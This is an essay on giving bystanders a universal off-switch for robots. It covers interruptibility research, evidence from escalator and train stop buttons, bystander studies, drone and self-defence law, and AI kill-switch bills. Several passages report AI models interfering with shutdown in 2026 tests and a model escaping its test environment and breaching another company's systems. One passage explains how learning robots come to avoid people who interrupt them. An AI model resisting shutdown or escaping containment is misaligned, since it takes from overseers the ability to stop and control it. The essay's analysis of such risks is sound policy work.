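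The model also includes only one person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a game where the person knows what the plan is worth and the robot doesn't, so the person's decision is useful to the robot. In the kitchen, the robot serves its owner. If he has told it to hold the visitor, it learns nothing about what he wants from her shouting, so it has no reason to obey her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second person to future work. They also found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, so manufacturers would have a commercial reason to make their robots more confident.

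In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study a different problem, which arises while a machine is learning by trial and error. They describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, less than sorting boxes, and the robot learns to stay indoors. In the same way, a robot might learn to avoid people who tend to press its switch.

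Their remedy is to make the machine learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning, for example, values each action by the best thing the robot could do next, even if an operator then forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses what the robot actually did next, so interruptions affect what it learns, though a small change fixes this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests the same problem in a simple simulated world. It lists policy-gradient methods, which engineers often use to train walking robots, among those that need modification to be safely interruptible.

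The guarantee requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, so that the machine can keep exploring. In the proof for the paper's most general learner, a press at step t works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is about 78% after 100 steps and 93% after a million, using natural logarithms. Each step is a new random draw, so someone who keeps pressing usually waits only a moment longer. That would still be unacceptable in an emergency stop, which ISO requires to override everything at all times.

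Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has given the machine the right goal, and they say they don't aim to make it "interruptible by anyone at any time". Safe interruptibility therefore can't replace a separate stop circuit, but it would be a good addition to a universal off-switch because it removes one reason for a robot to avoid people.

In 2026, researchers found in controlled tests that some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. A robot's software might therefore block a stop command even if the robot's owner is harmless, so the stop must not depend on that software. The receiver needs its own processor and power supply, and the robot's main computer should be unable to reprogram the receiver or switch it off. The receiver should also sit deep inside the body, where the robot can't cover it with its hand.

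Humanoids make this difficult because only their balancing software can stop them without a fall. The receiver could start its own timer when it signals the software to stop the robot, then cut power to the motors if they were still moving the robot when time ran out. The robot would then fall, which is dangerous, but usually less so than letting it keep moving after the stop signal fails. Cutting power to a drone high above a crowd could be more dangerous than leaving it on, so its receiver should also be able to release a parachute without the main computer.

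## Do people use a stop well when anyone may press it?

The best evidence of how people use an off-switch comes from the red stop button on public escalators, which anyone may press without training or permission. Pressing it usually makes riders safer.

### Two accidents on one escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that people walked past for over twenty minutes and nobody used the stop button, although it was close by and clearly marked. A member of staff switched the escalator off at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

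More than a dozen people went by, many of them on the staircase next to the escalator, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* puts the first emergency call at about 18 minutes, while Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived.

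Indifference doesn't fully explain this. Two of the passers-by tried to help by pulling briefly at McCluskey before moving on, but the escalator was far stronger than they were, and a button close by would have stopped it. Others saw a man lying at the foot of an escalator at that hour and may not have realized that it was strangling him.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator themselves. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and she fell backwards. The person ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez says the escalator stopped about two minutes after the accident.

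The campaign may have made the difference, but the two accidents can't establish that. Nobody has reported whether the rider who pressed the button had seen the campaign. That rider was also directly in front of the woman on the escalator, with a much better view of the danger than someone on a parallel staircase. News coverage of McCluskey's death could also have taught people about the button without the campaign.

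In 2011, an MBTA escalator failed and riders piled up on top of a man. NBC10 Boston reports that two people pulled riders off him while someone else hit the emergency stop. The pile of people at the bottom of the escalator made the danger easy to recognize.

Three accidents can't show how often people press in time. But the February case shows that a legal, free and clearly marked stop can go unused for twenty minutes within reach of people who could have saved a life. A universal off-switch would face the same problem, though people might think of it sooner than an escalator button because they would learn a single action for every machine. Even two minutes, as in the July accident, would be far too long if a robot were pressing on someone's chest.

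### When stopping causes the harm

An escalator that stops suddenly can throw people down it. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators used a "glide stop", which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). That takes about six seconds if the steps start at half a metre a second and slow down evenly. The emergency stop acts at once, because a person whose scarf is caught in the machinery can't wait that long. Anyone who presses it needlessly therefore puts other riders at risk of falling.

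Washington's transit authority therefore chose not to publicise its buttons. Its officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. They ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Perez takes this history from a 1989 newspaper report, so the authority changed its policy 37 years before McCluskey's accident.

London relies on the law instead. Its railway byelaws forbid people to stop an escalator except in an emergency, or to activate any emergency system "without reasonable cause". Offenders can be fined up to level 3 on the standard scale, currently £1,000. This wording protects someone who presses the button for a sensible reason and turns out to be wrong, whereas a rule against all false stops would punish that person as well as pranksters.

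Trains have had this trouble for much longer. In 1933, their alarm handles carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Penalties haven't ended the misuse. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each. Because trains share tracks, one false alarm can also delay passengers on other trains. A driverless car stopped in a tunnel could similarly hold up the traffic behind it, whereas a delivery robot stopped on a wide pavement would delay only its parcel.

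### Holland Park

A justified stop can also go badly. On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a busy Central Line train at Holland Park station in London. As the train pulled out, a passenger set off an emergency alarm, and the brakes stopped the train after about five metres, with part of the front carriage in the tunnel (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station*, 2014).

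The alarm worked as intended. It applies the brakes only while at least part of the train is at a platform. Anywhere else, the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with most emergencies better. In this long-established design, the same request leads to different safe states depending on where the train is.

The trouble began after the train stopped. The driver used the intercom to ask one carriage, probably the one where the alarm had first sounded, what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire. He thought he heard "there's a fight", so he left his cab to investigate and kept the doors locked. People in the other carriages heard nothing from him. Passengers set off seven alarms in all over almost three minutes. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, the first person climbed out between two carriages. Around 12 more followed, including children, climbing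 over safety barriers to reach the platform. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the stop.

There was no fire, and nobody reported an injury. But the line closed for 19 minutes, and another train stood in the tunnel behind. Investigators found that fear spread because passengers saw little or no response to the alarms, couldn't open the doors and saw no staff. They compared the case with a later one at South Kensington, where the smoke was heavier but passengers reportedly stayed calm.

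Much the same happened at Clapham Common in May 2023. About 100 of the 500 passengers got themselves out, some through broken windows, according to Railway Gazette. London Underground had used the Holland Park incident to train staff for several years and then dropped it from the syllabus. The chief inspector of rail accidents, quoted in RailAdvent's *Report released into uncontrolled evacuation of London Underground train*, said the lessons "may well have begun to fade".

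Both evacuations are relevant to a universal off-switch, even though a train has a driver and most robots don't. A stop signal doesn't include a reason, so whoever responds has to find out what is wrong. The Holland Park passengers could tell that the train had stopped, but they wanted to know whether anyone was coming and how to get out. A light or sound on the machine confirming that it had received the signal wouldn't answer those questions. A driverless car that halts with its doors locked and a smell of burning inside would cause the same fear, so stopping it should also let its passengers open the doors. The exception is somewhere like a live motorway lane, where a voice should tell them what to do.

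### How bystanders treat robots

Few people have had to decide whether to stop a stranger's robot, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of people who meet a robot in difficulty. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a box-shaped robot, about 60 centimetres high and with a sign that read "on delivery", on a university campus in Sydney. Hidden researchers drove it up to a puddle full of leaves, where it appeared to get stuck. Anyone who bent down and looked through a pair of lenses could read what the robot was unsure about and tell it whether to go on.

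People intervened 29 times in 15.5 hours across three sites, a rate the researchers call relatively low. They estimate that about 7 people a minute passed one site, 28 another and 5 the third. That comes to roughly 13,000 people over the whole study, or one intervention for every 455 people. The share of people who helped was somewhat higher, because 17 of the interventions came from groups. The traffic estimates are based on only 15 minutes of video per site.

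Passers-by were least likely to intervene at the busiest site, where about 930 people went by for each intervention, compared with a little over 200 at each of the other two. The larger crowd therefore brought hardly any extra help. People may leave a problem to others when many others are around, but the busiest site was also a route to public transport, so its crowd may have been in more of a hurry. The researchers also changed the robot between sessions, adding a waving flag and later a beep, which makes the sites harder to compare.

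Yu and colleagues then interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a rush. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone. Five of them said it was someone else's property, and one thought it "would just be rude to touch it". Three felt unqualified and expected a professional to deal with it. Some passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge.

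These answers should worry anyone who supports the switch. Respect for other people's property could keep a bystander from pressing it, as could the belief that an expert must be on the way. The study is only indirect evidence, though, because nobody was in danger and the robot was asking for advice. A person who wouldn't touch a hesitating delivery robot might well act if it were dragging a child. The Davis riders had less reason to worry about property, since a public escalator is there for everyone to use, but they still didn't press the stop.

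A more hopeful finding is that when somebody approached the robot, others often joined in, and two groups that met beside it ended up helping together. A first press might likewise encourage other people to pull the victim clear or call an ambulance.

Other people deliberately bother robots. In a Japanese shopping mall, children blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked and punched it. Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and their colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had treated it worst. Their reasons included curiosity about how the robot would react, enjoyment and copying other children. The study doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers chose children who had already misbehaved. It does suggest that a stop command would appeal to such children, because the robot would react every time they shouted it.

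Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who study how robots should handle spoken orders, describe a prankster who gives commands to a care robot while the woman it looks after is asleep. She can't object, and a robot that obeys everyone will do as he says. They argue that robots must be able to refuse some orders.

That argument is very strong for orders to do something. If the prankster tells the robot to throw away the woman's medicine, it should refuse, and an off-switch that can only stop the robot doesn't let him give that order. The argument is weaker for orders to stop. A robot that may refuse "stop" from a stranger may also refuse it from the visitor pinned against the kitchen wall, who is a stranger to it too. But a halt could also hurt the sleeping woman if she depends on the robot to turn her over or to notice that she has stopped breathing. Rather than refuse the order, the robot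 should protect her by entering a safe state in which it stops moving, keeps monitoring her and alerts a human carer, who can restart it.

### How many stops would be justified?

Real dangers are rare, so even a small rate of pranks could far outnumber them. The following numbers are invented to show how this works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a city has 10,000 robots and each meets 500 people a day, which makes 5 million meetings. If one meeting in 10,000 ends in a prank, there are 500 false stops a day. If one meeting in a million involves a real danger, and someone always stops the robot, there are 5 justified stops. The justified share is

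5 ÷ (5 + 500) ≈ 1%

If pranks fall a hundredfold, to one in a million meetings, there are 5 false stops a day and the share of stops made for real danger rises to 5 ÷ 10, or half. Halving the number of robots would not change this share, because it depends only on how common pranks are compared with dangers.

Greater Anglia's train alarms give a rough idea of how rare misuse might be. If its trains carried 80 million passengers in 2018, its 219 malicious alarms would be one for every 365,000 journeys, far rarer than the invented rate of one in 10,000. At Greater Anglia's rate, pranks would cause about 14 false stops a day in the city, and about a quarter of all stops would be justified. Pranks on delivery robots might be more common, though, because the prankster can walk away, whereas a train passenger faces a fine and has to share a carriage with the people he has delayed.

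Honest mistakes would add another 50 false stops a day if one person in 100,000 misread what a robot was doing and stopped it. Once pranks had fallen to 5 a day, only 5 of the 60 daily stops would be justified, or about 8%. Threatening pranksters would not reduce the number of honest mistakes.

The switch may be worth having even if only 1% of stops are justified. With 500 false stops a day, each robot is stopped needlessly about once every 20 days. If each justified stop prevents a serious injury and each false one wastes a few minutes, the city gains a great deal even with a hundred false stops for every justified one. The balance changes if a false stop can make someone fall or block an ambulance.

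The low share of justified stops would do more damage by making the people who respond careless. An employee who restarts halted robots remotely will soon do so without looking if 99 stops out of 100 are pranks, and will eventually restart one while someone's arm is caught in it. If half the stops were justified, he would check every time.

### Which remedies would help?

If people had to stand close to a robot to stop it, an attacker couldn't stop a whole district's robots from his flat. But this would do little about the 500 hypothetical pranks, which all happen when somebody meets a robot in the street. People already stop escalators as a prank, even though they have to stand at the button to do it.

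A record of who stopped the robot would deter more pranksters. Switches could carry a personal credential, and the robot could save a few seconds of video around each stop, which would also record people who stop it by shouting. If this deterred nine in ten pranksters, 50 pranks a day would remain and, leaving honest mistakes aside, the justified share of stops would rise to about 9%. A record would do little to deter young children. The robot's owner should have no access to the video or the log of credentials.

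Fines depend on that record, because a court can't fine someone nobody can identify. Fines could also deter people who see a real danger, which the simple calculation leaves out. The people in Sydney who thought it rude to touch a robot would be even less willing if they might be fined £1,000. If the threat of a fine removed 250 of the 500 pranks but also scared off half the people who saw a real danger, the share of justified presses would stay at 1% and more people would get hurt. A law should therefore follow London's "reasonable cause" wording, and the notice on the machine should say that honest mistakes carry no penalty.

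Replacing a full shutdown with a short pause would not reduce the number of false stops, but each one would cause much less delay. At Greater Anglia's 19 minutes each, 500 false stops a day would cause about 156 hours of delay. With a ten-second pause, the total would be 83 minutes. Children looking for a reaction might also lose interest in a robot that waits quietly and moves on.

A pause is dangerous if it ends while somebody still needs help. An escalator that restarted by itself after ten seconds would have gone on strangling McCluskey. The manual reset on an emergency stop prevents this kind of harm. A pause is acceptable only for a light, slow machine that is touching nobody, such as a delivery robot on an open pavement. A second press, or any contact with a person, should turn the pause into a full stop. With those limits, a pause is probably the most useful remedy for pranks, because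 it works without identifying anyone.

Training helps with the opposite failure, when nobody presses. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note the location of the stop buttons as they approach, which is sensible, but people would have to prepare for every escalator separately. Schools could teach a universal signal once, and children could practise it on a real robot, which might also satisfy some of their curiosity. Staff who answer stops need practice too, particularly with several alarms at once. The Holland Park driver had handled five alarms in the previous four years, reportedly each involving only one handle. Clapham Common suggests that such training must continue as long as the machines are in use.

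Visible marking is cheap and necessary, but the button near McCluskey was marked and nobody pressed it in time to save him. A better sign would give people permission to press the button as well as directions. After the July accident, an MBTA spokesperson said that "any member of the public can stop an escalator" (Elevator World, 2026). A similar sentence on every robot would reassure the people who thought they weren't meant to touch it.

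Washington's officials were right that a conspicuous button invites pranks. Suppose that with poor marking, people stop a robot in 2 of the city's 5 dangerous situations each day and stop one as a prank 250 times, and that clear marking doubles both figures. Two more people are then rescued every day, and there are 250 more false stops. If those false stops last about ten seconds each, they take up about 42 minutes of robot time across the whole city. The justified share of stops stays at 0.8%, so it doesn't reflect the extra rescues.

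## Who may lawfully stop someone else's machine today?

The visitor pinned against the kitchen wall may lawfully push, hit or break the robot to free herself, and the neighbour may do the same for her. But she would probably commit a federal offence if she used a radio jammer against a drone chasing her in the United States. The law gives remote stops mainly to owners, manufacturers and officials. No law or standard appears to give everyone a stop that works on any autonomous machine.

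### Self-defence against a robot

A person who uses force in self-defence must normally have a reasonable fear of imminent harm and respond in proportion to it. The fear can be mistaken, as long as an ordinary person in the same position might have shared it. A visitor who hits a robot because she thinks it is attacking her may therefore have a defence, even if it was only reaching past her for the kettle.

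In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), Froomkin and Colangelo treat a physical attack by a robot as the easy case, because people can usually use force to defend themselves. They focus on robots that trespass or seem to be spying, where the threat is harder to judge. They start from American common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, and note that regulations may override it for drones and driverless cars.

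Someone fighting off a human attacker has to limit the injury she does to him, but a robot is property, so the limit depends on what it is worth. In GE's interview *Robot Law*, Michael Froomkin calls self-defence a privilege, meaning a defence against the owner's claim for the damage. A person has to weigh the machine's value against the possible harm in a split second, and may damage it only if the two are roughly comparable. He points out that people therefore have less right to damage a drone the fancier it looks.

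A threat to someone's life outweighs the price of any household robot, but a threat to property may not. If a $20,000 humanoid is about to trample a $300 bicycle, breaking its leg with a spade would cost the robot's owner far more than the bicycle is worth, while pressing a stop button would delay him by a few minutes. A universal off-switch would therefore make the legal test much easier to meet, because a bystander could usually stop a machine without damaging it. This is one of the better legal arguments for the proposal, though it doesn't help when the halt itself does the damage, as when a drone falls out of the sky.

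Even a needless halt would seldom lead to a successful lawsuit. American tort law generally lets an owner sue for compensation over interference with his belongings only if it caused harm or deprived him of their use for a substantial time. Delaying a delivery robot for a minute probably doesn't qualify, but stopping a restaurant's whole fleet for an evening might. Criminal laws against tampering could apply in either case.

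Threats to privacy are more contentious. In their draft article *Self-Defense Against Robots*, Froomkin and Colangelo (2014) argue that people should have quite a broad right to act for themselves, because a court can't respond in time to a drone that is filming through a bedroom window and can do little once the recording is out. They also expect violent self-help to be reasonable fairly often while drones are new and frightening, even when the drone isn't spying.

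In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law at the University of Washington, says that tort law generally "frowns on self-help". He thinks someone who destroyed a drone would probably need to show that it physically threatened her, another person or perhaps her property to be safe from a counterclaim.

The few known cases fit Calo's description better. A California small-claims judge found that a man acted unreasonably when he had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, whether or not the drone was over the man's land. Froomkin and Colangelo, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, mention a New Jersey man who was charged with criminal mischief and possessing a weapon for an unlawful purpose after shooting at a drone. But a stray bullet can kill someone, so these cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat a person who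 made a drone land safely.

According to the University of Miami School of Law's *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on “Self-Defense Against Robots”*, Froomkin and Colangelo identify seven problems in current law, all involving uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. They also propose banning armed robots, requiring lights and markings that show what a robot can do, and fitting radio tags and serial numbers that identify its owner. If neighbours could see from a drone's markings that it had no camera, they would have little reason to knock it down.

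These rules would prevent some confrontations, but they wouldn't help the visitor once the robot had hold of her, although she could use a serial number to find out whom to sue. A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, also addresses armed robots. A ban on weapons would protect bystanders without requiring them to do anything, but a humanoid strong enough to pin an adult to a wall can injure someone without a weapon.

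### Why a bystander may not jam a drone

Under US law, a drone is an aircraft. Wilfully damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The word "disabling" could cover an off-switch signal that forces a drone to land undamaged. Someone who brought down a drone that was attacking a child could argue that she had no other choice, and a prosecutor might well decline to charge her. But the statute has no express exception for bystanders.

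A jammer drowns out a radio link with noise. The Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully with authorised radio communications, and federal law also bans the sale and use of jammers by the public. These laws make sense because a jammer aimed at a drone may also block a neighbour's emergency call. It may not even stop a drone that is following a stored route and needs no radio link.

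Sending a false command can also count as interference. In 2014, the hotel company Marriott paid $600,000 to settle a case with the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator. Staff at one of its Nashville hotels had used a system that sent messages to disconnect guests' own Wi-Fi hotspots. A forged stop signal works in much the same way.

Computer crime law is a further obstacle. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to send a command that intentionally impairs a computer without authorisation. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, which would include many robots. Someone who copied the cut-off signal for Unitree's robot dogs and used it on a stranger's dog would take a legal risk, even if the dog was frightening people.

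A lawful universal off-switch would avoid most of these problems. If the regulator reserved a frequency for stop signals, they wouldn't interfere with other radio traffic. If manufacturers had to fit a receiver that accepted stop signals from anyone, the sender would arguably have authorisation. But Congress would still need to protect people who used the switch in good faith, particularly on a drone.

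In 2018, Congress allowed the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to seize, disable or destroy drones that threaten certain places and events, and exempted the departments from statutes on aircraft sabotage, aircraft piracy, computer fraud, wiretapping and interference with satellites. A law on universal off-switches could give bystanders a much narrower exemption, because they would not need to intercept messages or take over a machine's controls.

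The Defense and Energy Departments have similar powers over drones near some of their own sites. In December 2025, Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local police and prison agencies, provided their officers complete federal training and use approved equipment. Many more people can lawfully stop a drone than a few years ago, but they are all trained officials. Anyone else, such as a parent whose child is under attack, has to rely on self-defence.

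### Police, firefighters and driverless cars

In January 2023, firefighters in San Francisco smashed the front window of a driverless taxi owned by the company Cruise to keep it from running over their hoses. City transport officials reported that the crew had already tried and failed to stop the car. The firefighters had the right to control traffic at the fire, but the car had no driver to take their orders.

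California has since given emergency workers better ways to reach the companies. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required driverless-car companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency workers. Each car must also have a two-way voice link, so that an officer standing beside it can talk to a remote operator. Emergency officials can send the company a "geofencing" message marking out an area on a map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

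Two minutes is fast enough to keep cars away from a burning building but far too slow when a car is about to hit someone, since a car travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time. The official has a legal right to give the instruction, but the company still operates the switch. As a result, thousands of officers don't need to be issued with a device that thieves could copy, but they depend on the company's staff and connections.

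That dependence can cause trouble when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped as a precaution at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and blocked roads. Waymo said a surge of requests to its remote staff had caused delays.

Passengers have a little more control than people in the street. A Waymo passenger can press a button to make the car pull over, but the button is a feature of the service and gives no rights to a pedestrian in front of the car.

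The law sometimes gives members of the public a way to stop a company's machine. Public escalators are one example. American fire codes also require filling stations to have a marked emergency shut-off for the pumps. Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868, which Perez cites in tracing the history of stops on railways, required longer-distance trains to give passengers a way to alert the crew.

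A law on robots could likewise require companies to provide the stop. But it couldn't rely on staff being nearby, because a delivery robot may be several streets from the nearest person who knows how it works.

### What manufacturers must build

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This control is for the people whom the organisation using the system has assigned to oversee it. The organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could assign a nurse to oversee a care robot, but Article 14 gives no such role to a patient's visitor.

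The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the earliest now begin in December 2027. Perez points out that the Act requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to consider it a risk, but doesn't specify who can order them to do so, what evidence the order needs or when they may restart the system.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to what a bystander needs. It requires most machines to have emergency stop devices that people can see clearly and reach quickly. As under the ISO standard, a machine is exempt if a stop would not reduce the risk. The regulation doesn't limit the use of these devices to the owner, so a pedestrian trapped by a large delivery robot could press its stop button.

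The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. Pedestrians have no access to that function, and the regulation does not require one signal that works on every manufacturer's machines.

It also leaves out aircraft, most road vehicles and machines built specially for the police or armed forces. Most electrical household appliances come under other EU rules, and the manufacturer of a kitchen robot might argue that the robot is one of them. European law will therefore soon require something like the button on the body for many robots in warehouses and on pavements, but not the signal that works from across the street.

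A Chinese draft standard from December 2026 for humanoid robots includes a control that would let a person end a robot's emotional mode with one touch. This could help someone who no longer wants the robot to behave like a companion, but it isn't an emergency stop, because the robot could still be physically hurting someone after it leaves that mode.

### Legal power and working equipment

Perez argues that a law on stopping machines has to answer four questions. What can people physically interrupt, and at what risk? Who has the authority to interrupt it, including when someone else objects? What evidence justifies it? And whose knowledge counts when people make or challenge the decision?

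Under the proposal for a universal off-switch, anyone could stop any autonomous machine based on what they saw. This works well when the danger is obvious without expert knowledge, as when a robot is dragging a child along a pavement. The problem is that it would also give a passer-by the authority to stop a robot doing chest compressions, even if they didn't understand what it was doing.

Perez also examined about 1,400 cases of harm from the public AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies coded the cases independently, under a protocol he fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 cases for analysis, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system.

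In some of the cases analysed, a stop had been possible but did not happen. For deepfakes, fraud, biased risk scores and similar harms, the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal authority. Someone could have intervened in practice, but no one had a clear power to do so. For physical harms, including those involving vehicles and robots, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical capacity to stop the system.

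This finding supports the case for better stop controls on robots, because a right to stop a machine achieves little without a working control, as the firefighters in San Francisco discovered. But the finding doesn't show that everyone needs a control, since a button for the operator's own staff might have been enough in some of these cases.

We can't use the 80% figure to estimate how often people fail to stop a dangerous robot. The database relies heavily on news reports, and a robot that someone halts before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news, so many successful stops are probably missing. Many of the entries also concern software, where stopping the system could mean something like taking a fake video offline.

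The coding adds some uncertainty too. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them can agree on the same mistake. They also had to judge whether a stop could have worked when nobody tried one, and a short news report may lack the facts to decide that. The difference between physical and informational harms is more plausible than any exact percentage because it fits what is known about the machines. For example, a platform can usually delete a video, but a pedestrian can't reach the brakes of a driverless car.

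Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, a result that is harder to interpret. Companies might watch their most autonomous systems more closely, or the failures of those systems might be easier to notice, but the result doesn't mean that autonomous systems are easier to stop.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. South Korea has a provision for the emergency shutdown of information services, but only when a government agency requests it. Perez found no American law specifically about AI that gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation.

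### Kill switches for AI software

The US government got round that lack of authority in June 2026 with export controls. It ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with a bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the government's use of export law as awkward and cites a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

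The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users, and suspend individual accounts. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

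The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, and loss of control, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone had died. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

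The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill has some equivalent of a safe state, because the Secretary would be asked to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving essential work to a backup. Lieu and Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

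In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies to recommend AI safety rules by 16 November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order didn't require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

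California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November, with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

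California's proposed test would allow officials to act at an earlier stage than the federal one. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of an AI model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The proposal is not binding until legislators pass it, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them on what he called "real shutdown authority".

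*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an older and much more ambitious proposal, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means for countries to halt dangerous AI development together. These would include ways to monitor advanced chips and enforce restrictions on their use. MIRI wants governments to build this capacity before they agree on whether to use it. It favours an eventual halt, but argues that even people who doubt its warnings about extinction should want the option, for example to deal with terrorism.

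### Why these switches are not for everyone

All three proposals give the switch to developers or governments, and there are good reasons for this with AI software. A model may run on thousands of computers in several data centres, where a member of the public has no button to press. The evidence of danger is usually in records that only the company can see. In the Hugging Face incident, even the company under attack stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

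A false stop would also affect far more people. The June order was supposed to exclude only foreign nationals, yet it cut off every user of two models. If anyone could do that, a single prank could interrupt the work of millions. Requiring an official to examine the evidence takes time, but preventing such disruption justifies the delay.

The kitchen robot, by contrast, is in one place, the visitor can see what it is doing, and halting it affects one household. She also can't wait for an official. Her injury would fall far below the bill's threshold of ten deaths, and the bill's definition of loss of control poorly fits a robot that is doing what its owner told it to do. The arguments for keeping the public away from a data-centre switch therefore don't justify keeping her away from the robot's switch.

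The two kinds of machine overlap when a robot depends on a model in a data centre. A shutdown order against the model could then affect every robot that uses it, including one carrying a patient downstairs. Each robot would need enough onboard software to reach a safe state after losing the connection. Using such an order to stop one robot in a visitor's kitchen would also halt thousands of harmless ones.

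## Who would gain power from such a switch?

The most ambitious argument for giving everyone an off-switch is that it would limit the power of governments. A ruler with armed machines no longer needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If everyone in the crowd could halt the machines, the population would regain the veto it had when rulers depended on soldiers.

### The veto argument

The novelist Daniel Suarez made the historical half of this argument in a 2013 talk, transcribed in Amara's *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. In 1400, power belonged to the very few people who could afford the best weapons. Gunpowder made armour and castles obsolete, and the size of an army began to matter more. Rulers had to rely on more of their people, so they started to share power with them. Suarez fears that autonomous weapons will reverse this, because they could let a handful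 of people wage war.

This history is oversimplified, because needing many soldiers doesn't guarantee democracy. Several twentieth-century dictators had mass armies and shared power with nobody. But a ruler who needs many soldiers does have to keep them on his side.

The LessWrong thread *Near-Term Risk*, which discusses the talk, adds that soldiers, unlike drones, can mutiny. Even Hitler had to convince people to follow him. The thread calls it unthinkable that American soldiers would decide one evening to murder everyone who opposed a would-be tyrant, but says an army of drones would do it without hesitation.

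A president whom people trust could also build a robot army and leave it to a successor whom they shouldn't trust. The author guesses that each election has a 5% chance of producing such a person. If that guess is right, the chance of at least one over 12 elections is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, which is still alarming. The author's figure of 62.5% over a lifetime is too high because it adds the separate chances together.

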